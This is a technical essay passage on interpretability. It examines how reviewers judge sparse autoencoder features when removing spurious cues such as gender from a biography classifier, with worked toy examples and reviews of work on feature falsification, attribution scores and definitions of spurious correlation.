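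Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing features with randomised networks. Someone assessing a judge could do this by mixing features from a randomised copy of the network into the list without telling the judge, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed random sentences into theirs. A judge who describes the random features elaborately is probably reading too much into the real ones as well.

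### Trying to prove a description wrong

All of these problems are easier to find by testing the description on texts chosen to make it fail. If a judge thinks a feature detects medicine but it responds only to nursing, the description will still pass a test on passages about football, because the feature doesn't activate on them. A passage about surgery that doesn't activate the feature would show that the description is too broad.

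In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use sentence similarity to find such near misses. They report that these sentences were more effective at proving explanations wrong and exposed biases in existing methods. A structured format and repeated revision also improved the explanations. For the biography classifier, useful near misses would be texts about women who aren't nurses and men who are.

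In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied a harsher test to features that earlier methods would identify as encoding reasoning. In their data, reasoning appears alongside phrases like "let's break down", much as profession appears alongside gender in the ambiguous set. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary text.

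They first inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text. This significantly raised the strength of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. That range is generous because it counts small effects and takes the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations from the three main models, 44 per cent of the features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) and 26 per cent showed a negligible one.

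The next test used features from this last group. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read each feature's strongest examples and proposed a description. It then wrote ordinary texts that fitted the description, and rewrote the reasoning passages to keep their content but no longer fit it. An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its highest strength on the original passages, and a rewritten passage counted if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that strength. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified the feature using all the evidence. It accepted none of the 248 features as encoding reasoning.

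This is good evidence that the strongest examples had suggested the wrong description for many of these features. But because no feature was accepted, the experiment can't show that a real reasoning feature would have passed. A persistent search may also find counterexamples that rarely occur in practice, but someone repairing a classifier needs to know how the feature behaves on ordinary biographies.

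The half-strength threshold would also have missed the problem with the invented nursing feature. The feature's highest strength is about 9, so it would have to reach 4.5 on a text for that text to count against the description. On a biography of a female professor, it reaches only 2 on any single token, but its total strength on the ten pronouns is greater than its total on the nursing words in the male nurse's biography. If a classifier averages the feature's strength over the text, the test should use that average too.

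Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features that follow simple cues. They write an activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a constant cue, such as a recurring word, and g is everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same behaviour. The variable part is random and spread over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. With an ideal dictionary that contains all k directions, a penalty of λ on total strength reduces each strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. A strong cue survives, but the variable part consists of many small pieces that mostly disappear. On average, its surviving squared length is at most

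b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For example, let a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 101. The cue keeps 56 per cent of its squared length, and the variable part keeps at most 1.4 per cent.

For biographies, this suggests that an SAE will more readily produce a feature for "she" than one for doing a nurse's job, which people can describe in many ways. When top examples suggest an abstract concept, a judge should therefore check whether a few words would explain them equally well. The model is highly simplified and leaves out how real SAEs learn, so Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments rather than to predict how many features will fail.

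### Agents that run the tests

Researchers have started to automate the whole cycle of guessing and testing with agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on the results. *SAGE* (2025) keeps several candidate explanations for a feature, tests them against its real activations and revises them over several turns. This suits features that respond to more than one pattern, like the invented nursing feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a feature's published examples and promoted tokens, tests its guesses on real activations and can rank competing guesses by seven measures. *From Input to Output* tests what activates a feature, how the feature affects the output and how the two are connected, and saves successful ways of revising a description to reuse later.

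*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the problem by giving the agent a concept and asking it to find the matching feature. The agent can submit up to 64 of its own texts at a time and see which features they activate. It then chooses one feature, which the researchers test on texts the agent has never seen. This is a useful safeguard, because an agent that could see those texts might adjust its answer to fit them.

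These agents look for what a feature responds to or does, but a person would still have to decide whether the classifier may use it. The agents could help by writing the missing texts, such as biographies of male nurses and female professors, and the 67 features in the original SHIFT experiment would be few enough to test. But an agent that starts from ten passages about nursing will probably write more of the same, and will vary the pronouns only if something leads it to suspect gender. A sample of the feature's weaker activations in biographies would show the pronouns even if nobody suspected gender.

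## Can a feature's causal role differ from what its examples suggest?

A judge can describe perfectly what makes a feature fire and still be wrong about how it affects the classifier. For each feature, an SAE has encoder weights, which determine when the feature fires, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the activation when it fires. Top-activating examples are evidence about the encoder weights, but the classifier's output depends on the decoder direction.

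A feature's causal role can differ considerably from what its examples suggest. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was about 0.8 for sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B, but only about 0.55 in the early layers. It was much lower throughout Llama-3.1-8B, another open model.

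### What an attribution score measures

Karvonen and colleagues use the attribution score I = (d · P)(a₊ − a₋), which is the product of two terms. For example, the probe might separate nurses (the positive class) from professors.

- d · P is the dot product of the feature's decoder direction and the probe's weights. It is the amount by which the probe's score rises when the feature's strength rises by one. If the two are at right angles, it is zero, and the feature has no effect on the probe however often it fires.
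- a₊ − a₋ is the feature's average strength in nurses' biographies minus its average strength in professors'. This term filters out features that fire equally on both classes and so do nothing to separate them.

In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, let the probe's weights be P = (1.5, −1). Three features might then have these scores:

| What the examples suggest | d | d · P | a₊ | a₋ | I |
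|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital words | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Punctuation | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| The word "the" | (0, −1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The hospital feature contributes very little to the probe's output because its direction is almost at right angles to the probe's weights. A judge would still expect it to matter, since it is five times as strong in nurses' biographies as in professors'. The punctuation feature looks irrelevant but contributes more than 13 times as much as the hospital feature.

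When the probe is applied directly to the SAE's output, the gap between the average nurse's score and the average professor's is exactly the sum of all the features' attribution scores, plus a contribution from the SAE's error term. Deleting the punctuation feature therefore narrows the gap by 0.54. The number of biographies whose classification changes depends on how close their scores were to the threshold.

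A high score shows that the classifier uses a feature, but not whether it should. The punctuation feature would score 0.54 under any of three explanations. Nurses may list their qualifications after their names, separated by commas, so that punctuation carries information about profession. The nurses' biographies may instead come from a website that favours short sentences, which would be an accident of data collection. Or, since every nurse in the ambiguous set is a woman, the feature could reflect a difference in how people write about women and men.

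A low score on the ambiguous set doesn't prove that a feature is harmless either. Suppose a feature's average strength rises by 1 if the subject is a woman and by another 1 if the subject is a professor. Female nurses and male professors both average 1, so the attribution score is zero and the feature is never shown to the judge. But female professors average 2 and male nurses average 0. If d · P is positive, the feature pushes the probe's prediction towards "nurse" for female professors and has no effect for male nurses. Training on the ambiguous set doesn't favour this direction, but the direction may overlap with one that the probe does use.

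The formula is exact only if the SAE and the probe are at the same layer. In the original SHIFT experiment, the candidates came from 16 SAEs between the embedding and layer 4, so later layers transformed most features' contributions before they reached the probe. The simplest estimate of a feature's effect on the probe uses the gradient at one point. Marks and colleagues found that this underestimated some effects in the earliest layers, so they took gradients at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

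### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Several research groups have tested how much a feature's inputs and outputs differ, but they studied the text a language model writes, not a classifier.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from three kinds of evidence about a feature. The first is the feature's top-activating examples. The second is a projection, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. The third is the set of tokens whose scores change most when the feature is amplified on 32 random snippets of text.

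The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated three sets of text, one with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. GPT-4o mini had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

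For SAE features on the main activations of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on examples passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for those based on the projection and 54.9 per cent for those based on amplification (each ±2.2 points). Descriptions based on examples generally did better on the input test. On both tests, combining all three kinds of evidence generally beat using any one kind.

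Correct guesses inflate both figures and narrow the gap between them to seven points. If GPT-4o mini guessed whenever it couldn't tell, it recognised the feature's effect from about 24 per cent of the example-based descriptions and 35 per cent of the projection-based ones. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, which the researchers found fairly noisy.

They also compared the example-based and projection-based descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41 features, and the projection gave a broader concept than the examples for 23. For another 23, they described different but compatible aspects. For example, one feature fires on passages about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13, they had no clear relation. This comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both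 tests, so the share of unrelated pairs among all features may well be higher.

Output evidence can also help when a judge has no examples. The researchers wrote prompts for 1,850 features that had never fired on the text used to collect examples, based on the tokens those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the main activations, but only 9 per cent of those from the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

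*SAEs Are Good for Steering* gives every feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among its 20 most promoted tokens. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability and rank of its promoted tokens. The researchers sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total.

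In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

One layer-8 feature fires on the word "primary" and also promotes it, so the passages that activate it match the tokens it promotes. But its output score is almost zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of zero, so the tokens that activate it most don't include "hair". Amplifying it moderately still produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

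The researchers also tested the output score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's internal activations to influence what it writes. Dropping features with low output scores raised the average result on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The researchers report a larger improvement, of two to three times, because they compare the filtered results with lower scores from the AxBench paper. The filter also seems to drop the concepts attached to the discarded features, which would leave an easier set. The result still supports the main claim, because features chosen for what activates them differed widely in what they did.

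### Evidence from the weights alone

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* classifies features without example texts. It multiplies the encoder weights by the model's input embeddings to estimate which tokens activate a feature, and multiplies the decoder direction by the output matrix to find which tokens the feature promotes. A feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

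By this standard, the promoted tokens form a coherent group for 24 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B, 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 21 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds, and the share for Gemma-2-9B ranges from 10 to 51 per cent. A feature that fails the standard may still have a clear meaning that a list of similar words wouldn't express, such as a grammatical role. Even so, a judge will often see promoted tokens with no obvious theme.

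To check that the semantic features have an effect, the researchers ablated up to 100 of them at each sampled layer and compared each with a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position. Ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its top promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the non-semantic feature. It also changed the model's predictions more across the vocabulary. But the researchers tested each semantic feature where it fires most strongly, and although they matched the lengths of the two decoder directions, they apparently didn't match how strongly the features fired. The semantic feature may therefore have had a larger effect partly because it was more active.

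Other features mainly influence attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. In a simulation based on the weights, 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B, 40 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B directed nearly all their attention to ten or fewer other features. Ablating these features changed the next layer's attention much more than ablating comparison features did, although that comparison has the same weakness.

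This could matter for the original SHIFT experiment, where attention layers lie between many of the candidate features and the probe. A feature that fires on commas might change which words' information the model combines, and so affect the probe's output without encoding anything about nurses or women. Neither its passages nor its promoted tokens would show this. In Karvonen and colleagues' single-layer version, no attention layer lies between the ablated features and the probe.

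### Do promoted tokens solve the problem?

Looking at promoted tokens only partly solves this problem, because they reflect a feature's effect on next-word prediction, whereas the biography classifier is a probe on an inner layer. Ignoring the model's final normalisation step, a feature promotes a token t according to d · uₜ, where uₜ is the token's column in the output matrix. Its effect on the probe depends on d · P, which can be very different. In the toy model, if the output vector for "patient" is (1.2, 1.6), each unit of the hospital feature raises the score of "patient" by 2.0 but the probe's score by only 0.1. A judge who saw "patient" among the promoted tokens would become more confident that the feature affects the classifier, even though its effect is very small.

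Marks and colleagues gave their judges token lists made by ablating each feature. These lists have an advantage over a projection because they show an actual effect. But part of that effect arises in layers after the one the probe uses, so the lists can include changes that don't affect the classifier.

Promoted tokens are still worth showing to the judge. If a feature promotes "husband" and "née", its decoder direction probably carries information about gender, which the probe may use. A mismatch between passages and promoted tokens, as with business and war, is also a sign that the first description is incomplete. Promoted tokens are least useful in early layers, where they often repeat the tokens that activate the feature.

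A more relevant display would include the feature's average strength in each class, the biographies in which it contributes most to the probe's score, and d · P. For a linear probe on the SAE's output, the feature's contribution to the score for one biography is d · P times its average strength there, so the display would take almost no computation to produce. It would draw the judge's attention to the punctuation feature, but the judge would still have to work out whether the punctuation reflects profession, gender or a website's style.

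### Features that carry both signals

Even a judge who knows a feature's exact effect may have no good verdict to give. Suppose a feature adds 1.5 to a biography's score if the subject is a nurse and another 1.5 if the subject is a woman, and the classifier predicts "nurse" when the total is above zero. The other features together contribute −1 for every professor. They contribute +1 for the half of nurses whose biographies describe their work in detail, and −1 for the other half. These are the accuracies in per cent:

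| Treatment of the mixed feature | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female professors | Male professors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Remove | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Halve its strength | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Remove only the gender part | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Keeping the feature misclassifies every female professor, and removing it misclassifies half the nurses. A designer who cares most about worst-group accuracy would remove it, but the removal would still be both correct and wrongful. Halving the feature's strength gives a better average than keeping or removing it, but finding the right fraction would require the balanced labels that SHIFT is designed not to need.

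The best edit removes only the gender part, which is possible only if the dictionary represents the two parts separately. The gap between the neuron and feature skylines on the biographies suggests that SAE features separate the two better than neurons do. Marks and colleagues also studied how Pythia-70M matches verbs to their subjects. With SAE features, fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison somewhat favours the features, because their components include SAE error terms, each of which can carry a lot of mixed information.

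There is only indirect evidence on whether larger dictionaries would separate signals further. On the Pythia-70M biographies, Karvonen and colleagues reached 90 per cent profession accuracy with one TopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest features for each token, compared with 88 per cent for the original 16 SAEs. The TopK SAE presumably came from the set they trained, whose dictionaries have 8 or 32 times as many directions as an activation has entries, compared with 64 times in the original. If so, the smaller dictionary gave the better result. However, the designs and training also differed, and the accuracies don't show how many features mixed gender with profession.

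A larger dictionary can also split one signal into several features that are each too weak to notice. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* gives a simple derivation in which two features with directions αx and (1 − α)x replace one with direction x, and each gets only its share of the original score. The paper suggests splitting as a possible reason fewer features passed its attention thresholds in Llama's larger dictionary, but doesn't test this.

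Attribution scores divide in the same way. If six equal features replaced the punctuation feature, each would score 0.09. A cut-off of 0.1 would hide all six from the judge, although together they would still contribute 0.54.

Steering experiments support considering related features together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best results across several methods and tasks. Features whose directions were close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that the selection should include these neighbours. A SHIFT judge who removes one gender feature should also check for similar ones, though deleting features may work differently from amplifying them.

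Splitting may also produce narrower features that mix concepts. Absorption can create features for combinations, such as "she" in medical passages, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. A feature for female nurses fires on fewer texts than a general nursing feature, but it mixes gender with profession, which the general feature may not do.

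## When is a correlated attribute a legitimate part of the task?

On Gemma-2-2B, where the probe had mostly learned profession, Karvonen and colleagues removed the profession features and kept the gender features. They did this for nurses and professors, and for architects and journalists. On Pythia-70M, they removed gender in the usual way. The table gives the best accuracies, in per cent, that they reached with any SAE.

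| Model and professions | Removed | Gender before | Gender after | Profession before | Profession after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, professor and nurse | Gender | 77 | 52 | 72 | 91 |
| Pythia, architect and journalist | Gender | 86 | 53 | 63 | 88 |
| Gemma, professor and nurse | Profession | 64 | 83 | 86 | 65 |
| Gemma, architect and journalist | Profession | 69 | 94 | 80 | 55 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the edits raised gender accuracy by 19 and 25 points and lowered profession accuracy by 21 and 25. Karvonen and colleagues counted this as a success, but a designer who wanted to tell nurses from professors would consider it serious damage.

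They made the reversal because a probe that hardly uses gender leaves little to repair, so it can't show whether one SAE is better than another. How much the probe used gender also depended on batch size, the number of biographies per training step. With large batches, its gender accuracy stayed below 55 per cent, while smaller batches produced a more even mixture. So in this benchmark, what the probe had learned determined which cue was "unintended". Someone repairing a real classifier has to start from its purpose and tell the judge what that purpose is.

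Researchers generally call a correlation *spurious* if a model can exploit it in the training data but should not rely on it. A *legitimate* correlation is one that the designers would accept as a reason for a prediction. These definitions leave "should" and "accept" undefined, and more precise definitions classify the same attribute differently.

### A patient's sex in a blood test

Suppose a blood test counts as abnormal below 13 for men and below 12 for women. A classifier reads a patient's sex and result, and has to decide whether the result is abnormal. These are invented figures for 100 men and 100 women:

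| Result | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | 20 (abnormal) | 40 (abnormal) |
| From 12 to 13 | 20 (abnormal) | 20 (normal) |
| Above 13 | 60 (normal) | 40 (normal) |

Any doctor would use the patient's sex here, but not every definition of a spurious correlation permits it.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single feature should carry information about the label in a test of language understanding. The word "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic, and looks at the context. They call such a task a competency problem, and count every correlation in it between a single feature and the label as spurious.

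For the blood test, this criterion oddly makes the patient's sex acceptable but not the blood result. Sex alone carries no information about the label, because 40 per cent of both men and women are labelled abnormal. A blood result below 12 is enough to determine the label.

Gardner and colleagues needn't apply it here, since they accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Even for language, though, the criterion is very strict. With two equally common labels, their statistical test flags a word if the share of its n appearances that go with one label is above

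1/2 + z / (2√n)

where z sets how demanding the test is. With z = 4, a word that appears 100 times must go with one label 70 per cent of the time, but for a word that appears 10,000 times, 52 per cent is enough. They applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Even "for" and "to" stood out, because they are so common that a slight preference for one label counts as strong statistical evidence.

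A SHIFT judge using this criterion would have to reject nearly every candidate, because the method selects features for their individual effect on the classifier. The judge could avoid this only by disputing what counts as a single feature. Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of words as the unit is somewhat arbitrary, and an SAE feature from a later layer may already combine several words with their context.

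Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a different idea. If an attribute shouldn't matter, changing it shouldn't change the prediction. They call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. In the blood test, a classifier that is invariant to sex must give a man and a woman with a result of 12.5 the same answer, and so must be wrong about one of them. The best such classifier gets 180 of the 200 patients right.

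*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that an attribute can be uninformative without being safe to change, and vice versa. In its toy language of restaurant reviews, a parameter α controls how often pizza gets praise and sushi gets complaints. The chance that a pizza review is favourable is (1 + α)/2, or 80 per cent if α is 0.6, yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment. If a word like "wasn't" appears in half of all favourable sentences and half of all unfavourable ones, it carries no information about sentiment, but deleting it reverses the meaning. Like negation in this example, the patient's sex in the blood test is uninformative but not safe to change.

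Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, in cases that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in cases that have neither. For the feature "male" and the label "abnormal", they are

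- necessity: 20 of the 40 abnormal men would be normal if they were women, or 0.5
- sufficiency: 20 of the 60 normal women would be abnormal if they were men, or 0.33

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. They concede that this makes almost every feature somewhat spurious, so in practice they reserve the word for features with low sufficiency. They divide these features by necessity. A film's title in a review is irrelevant, because changing it does not affect the sentiment. The word "not" is necessary but not sufficient, because even a perfect reader needs both it and the rest of the sentence.

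This distinction matters for ablation, which is suitable for irrelevant features, but ablating a necessary feature removes information that every correct reader needs. The two probabilities are averages, however. Sex is decisive for every result between 12 and 13 and makes no difference to the others, so a judge who saw only very low results would conclude that it is irrelevant.

| Attribute | Informative by itself? | Can changing it change the correct label? | Joshi and colleagues' category |
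|---|---|---|---|
| "Titanic" in a film review | Yes, if the data favour famous films | Rarely | Irrelevant |
| "Not" in a pair of sentences | Usually | Yes | Necessary |
| Sex in the blood test | No | Yes, between 12 and 13 | Necessary for those results |
| "She" in the ambiguous set | Yes | No | Irrelevant |

All of these definitions still depend on the designers' judgement. Gardner and colleagues' criterion depends on whether the goal is to test understanding. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, in which an analyst chooses a property that the analyst believes should be causally irrelevant to the label. Joshi and colleagues' definition requires someone to decide what the correct label would be after a change, and they say domain knowledge can often settle this. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without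 such knowledge.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

In the blood test, sex affects the correct label in only one way. But an attribute often has several effects, and the designers may approve of only some of them.

Suppose 10 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women have a certain disease. Doctors suspect it less in women, so they find 90 per cent of the sick men but only 60 per cent of the sick women. The medical records then show the disease in 9 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women. Two causal paths lead from sex to the recorded diagnosis:

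- sex → physiology → disease → recorded diagnosis
- sex → doctor's suspicion → testing → recorded diagnosis

A hospital's choice of records could add a correlation between sex and diagnosis that sex doesn't cause. If some of the records come from a specialist clinic that treats mostly men, the choice of clinic affects both the share of men in the data and the share of positive diagnoses.

Under a path-based criterion, an attribute may influence the prediction only through permitted paths. Fairness researchers call a variable that is allowed to carry this influence a resolving variable. Here, physiology would be a resolving variable but a doctor's suspicion would not.

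The criterion matches most people's intuitions about the example, but a SHIFT judge couldn't apply it. Men are three times as likely as women to have a recorded diagnosis. Physiology accounts for a factor of 2 and unequal testing for a factor of 1.5. A classifier that keeps its feature for sex can learn the full factor of 3, and one that loses all information about sex treats men and women as equally at risk. The judge can only keep or remove the feature, and neither choice produces the correct factor of 2. The designers would need better labels, for example from testing a random sample of women.

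Veitch and colleagues describe similar paths in text. In one of their causal graphs, the text causes the label, as when readers decide whether a product review is helpful. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful, so sentiment affects helpfulness through the text. Sentiment and helpfulness can also share a cause. If books attract cheerful reviewers and book buyers vote generously, cheerful reviews will get more votes even if their tone doesn't make them more helpful. Veitch and colleagues say that the analyst has to judge, for each application, whether either dependence is spurious. They also note that an invariant classifier ignores all text that the attribute influences, even if that text would be useful in every setting.

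In their other graph, the label causes the text, as when a critic's rating shapes what the critic writes. What to check depends on the graph. If the text causes the label, and the attribute and label share a cause, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of the attribute (demographic parity). If the label causes the text, its predictions must be independent of the attribute among cases with the same label (equalised odds).

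These conditions can conflict. A perfect test for the disease above would flag 10 of every 100 men and 5 of every 100 women. It would satisfy equalised odds, because it finds every sick person and flags no healthy one in either group, but violate demographic parity, because it flags men twice as often as women. To flag 7.5 per 100 in both groups, the test would have to miss at least a quarter of the sick men and flag some healthy women. We can't use the graphs to decide which condition is right for this disease, because representing physiological risk requires an arrow from the attribute to the label that bypasses the text, and neither graph has one.

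Choosing the wrong condition can also fail to make a classifier ignore the attribute. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that they carried a meaningless signal correlated with the rating. They then trained classifiers with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. Changing the signal changed 1.4 per cent of predictions with the penalty that matched the graph, while the lowest figure with the mismatched penalty was 2.8 per cent. In a related experiment on real reviews, the mismatched penalty made a classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment, the attribute it was supposed to ignore.

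The choice of path also affects what counts as bias. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined tests that compare a model's answers to questions about photographs of women and men, such as whether the person could become a teacher. In these tests, gender is the attribute of interest, and objects, colours and backgrounds are unwanted cues that are correlated with it. In four standard benchmarks, a classifier given only a list of the objects in each photograph identified the person's gender correctly 71 to 81 per cent of the time. Hiding a tenth of the objects changed the measured bias of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20 per cent on average.

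Hirota and colleagues conclude that these tests often measure responses to spurious features rather than gender bias. That is right if gender bias means only the direct effect of a person's gender on the answer. But suppose a model rates women as worse engineers because photographs of women contain more kitchen equipment. The women are still worse off, and someone who cares about the total effect of gender would count the equipment's effect on the ratings as part of the bias.

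Their largest percentages also need care, because they are relative to the original gap between women and men. A 165 per cent change, about the size of one they report, could mean that a gap grew from 2 to 5.3 percentage points.

### Insults, long answers and a women's health clinic

Words for groups of people are a difficult case for a classifier that detects abusive posts. In the experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, a rule that removed every feature with prominent gendered words made the classifier fairer but lowered its macro F1 by four points.

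Part of that loss is understandable. In "these girls are terrible", replacing "girls" with "films" turns an insult into a criticism of films, so the word is necessary for the label. Replacing it with "boys" leaves an insult. It would be reasonable to require the classifier to treat girls and boys alike but still recognise that the sentence is about people.

Deleting a feature for "girls" may remove the information that a sentence is about people, as well as which group it mentions. If the dictionary has a general feature for people and narrower ones for women and men, a judge can keep the general feature and remove the narrower ones.

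Swapping one group for another can change how abusive a comment is. "Get back to the kitchen" is an old insult to women, and it usually has much less force when the target is a man, so a classifier that ignored the target's gender would miss some abuse.

Answer length raises a similar problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by predicting which ones people prefer. Raters may prefer a longer answer because it contains a step the user needs, or because they are hurried and take length as a sign of effort. If the task is to predict what raters will choose, both reasons are legitimate grounds for a higher score. If the task is to identify the more helpful answer, only the added content should count. Designers could test for this by padding an answer with repetition, which shouldn't raise its score, and by deleting a necessary step, which should lower it.

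A feature that measures only length can't distinguish a useful step from padding. A judge who keeps the feature accepts the influence of both, and one who removes it may lose some information about how complete an answer is. The amount lost depends on whether other features represent the content itself.

One of Wu and colleagues' features raises a similar problem with tone. It fires on phrases like "It could be" and "Maybe you", and GPT-4o-mini rated it relevant to helpfulness. Hedging is helpful if the chatbot has good reason to be unsure, but it can also be a way to avoid answering. The ten printed fragments are too short to show which is more common. A designer who wants honest answers and one who wants direct answers could disagree about this feature even after reading the full conversations.

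The biographies have hard cases too. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of a women's health clinic, and the balanced set contains 100 people in each group:

| Group | Biographies that mention a women's health clinic |
|---|---|
| Female nurses | 20 |
| Male nurses | 5 |
| Female professors | 2 |
| Male professors | 1 |

Of the 28 people whose biographies mention such a clinic, 25 are nurses and 22 are women, so the feature is correlated with both profession and gender. But it also helps to tell professions apart within each gender, since 20 of the 22 women and 5 of the 6 men are nurses. A simple pronoun feature would not help within a gender, because "she" is as common in the biographies of female professors as in those of female nurses.

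Someone who wants the most accurate classifier has good reason to keep the clinic feature. But the feature helps four times as many female nurses as male ones, which is a reason to remove it if the goal is to recognise both equally often. The ambiguous set would not help with either goal, because it contains only the 20 female nurses and the one male professor.

Joshi and colleagues' two probabilities aren't enough to decide whether a correlated attribute is a legitimate part of the task. Deleting the mention of a clinic from a nurse's biography would rarely change the correct label, because the biography usually contains other evidence. Adding it to a professor's biography wouldn't change the correct label either. The mention is therefore irrelevant by their definitions, even though it is useful evidence. The probabilities measure whether a cue decides the label, but many useful cues in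 a long text only make one label more likely.

### Disagreement about purpose

If judges disagree because they have different purposes in mind, treating their disagreement as random error is misleading.

Suppose ten judges assess 60 features of the biography classifier. Twenty clearly encode gender, 20 clearly encode profession, and 20 are mixed, like the clinic feature. All ten understand every feature, but five want the most accurate classifier and keep all the mixed features, while the other five want equal treatment and remove them. On a second panel, all the judges have the same purpose, but none can make sense of the mixed features, so each judge flips a coin to decide whether to keep each one.

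| | Panel divided over purpose | Panel that flips coins |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to remove a mixed feature | 5 of 10 | About 5 of 10 |
| Average kappa between two judges | 0.67 | About 0.67 |
| Agreement between two judges | Either 100 or 67 per cent | Mostly 76 to 91 per cent |

These panels have the same average vote and the same average kappa, but they need different remedies. Clearer examples or better training could help the judges who answer at random, but wouldn't change any verdicts on the divided panel, where everyone has already read the features correctly.

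The difference between the two panels is visible in the individual verdicts. On the divided panel, the judges fall into two groups, and judges in the same group always agree. On the other panel, all pairs of judges agree about equally often. Publishing only the majority verdict or the average score discards this information.

A majority vote also sets the classifier's purpose without anyone deciding what it should be. If 60 per cent of potential judges favour equal treatment, about two thirds of randomly chosen panels of five will remove all 20 mixed features, and the other third will keep them all. The resulting classifiers will differ systematically, even though each follows a majority vote.

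Real disagreements will seldom have a single cause. A judge may misread a feature and also have an unusual view of the task, or may misread the feature and then cite a purpose to defend that reading. To separate the causes, a study could have every judge describe the feature first and then judge its relevance under each of the two purposes. If the judges agree once the purpose is fixed, their original disagreement was about what the classifier is for. If they still disagree, they probably understand the feature differently, or the statement of purpose is too vague.

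### Can a written guideline settle it?

A practical objection is that most of this philosophy is unnecessary. Many features fire on pronouns, first names or professional titles, and a page of instructions can cover how to treat them. The designers are also the right people to decide what the classifier is for, and if they write down their decision, judges no longer have to supply their own purposes.

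There is some evidence that instructions change verdicts. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' stricter rule led their annotator to reject features that the crowd had kept. When Singla and Feizi changed their definition of a spurious attribute, a dog's limbs went from spurious to core. But neither study measured agreement before and after the change. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a written rubric, but they also report no agreement figure. Guidelines plausibly make judges more consistent about SAE features, but these experiments don't test that.

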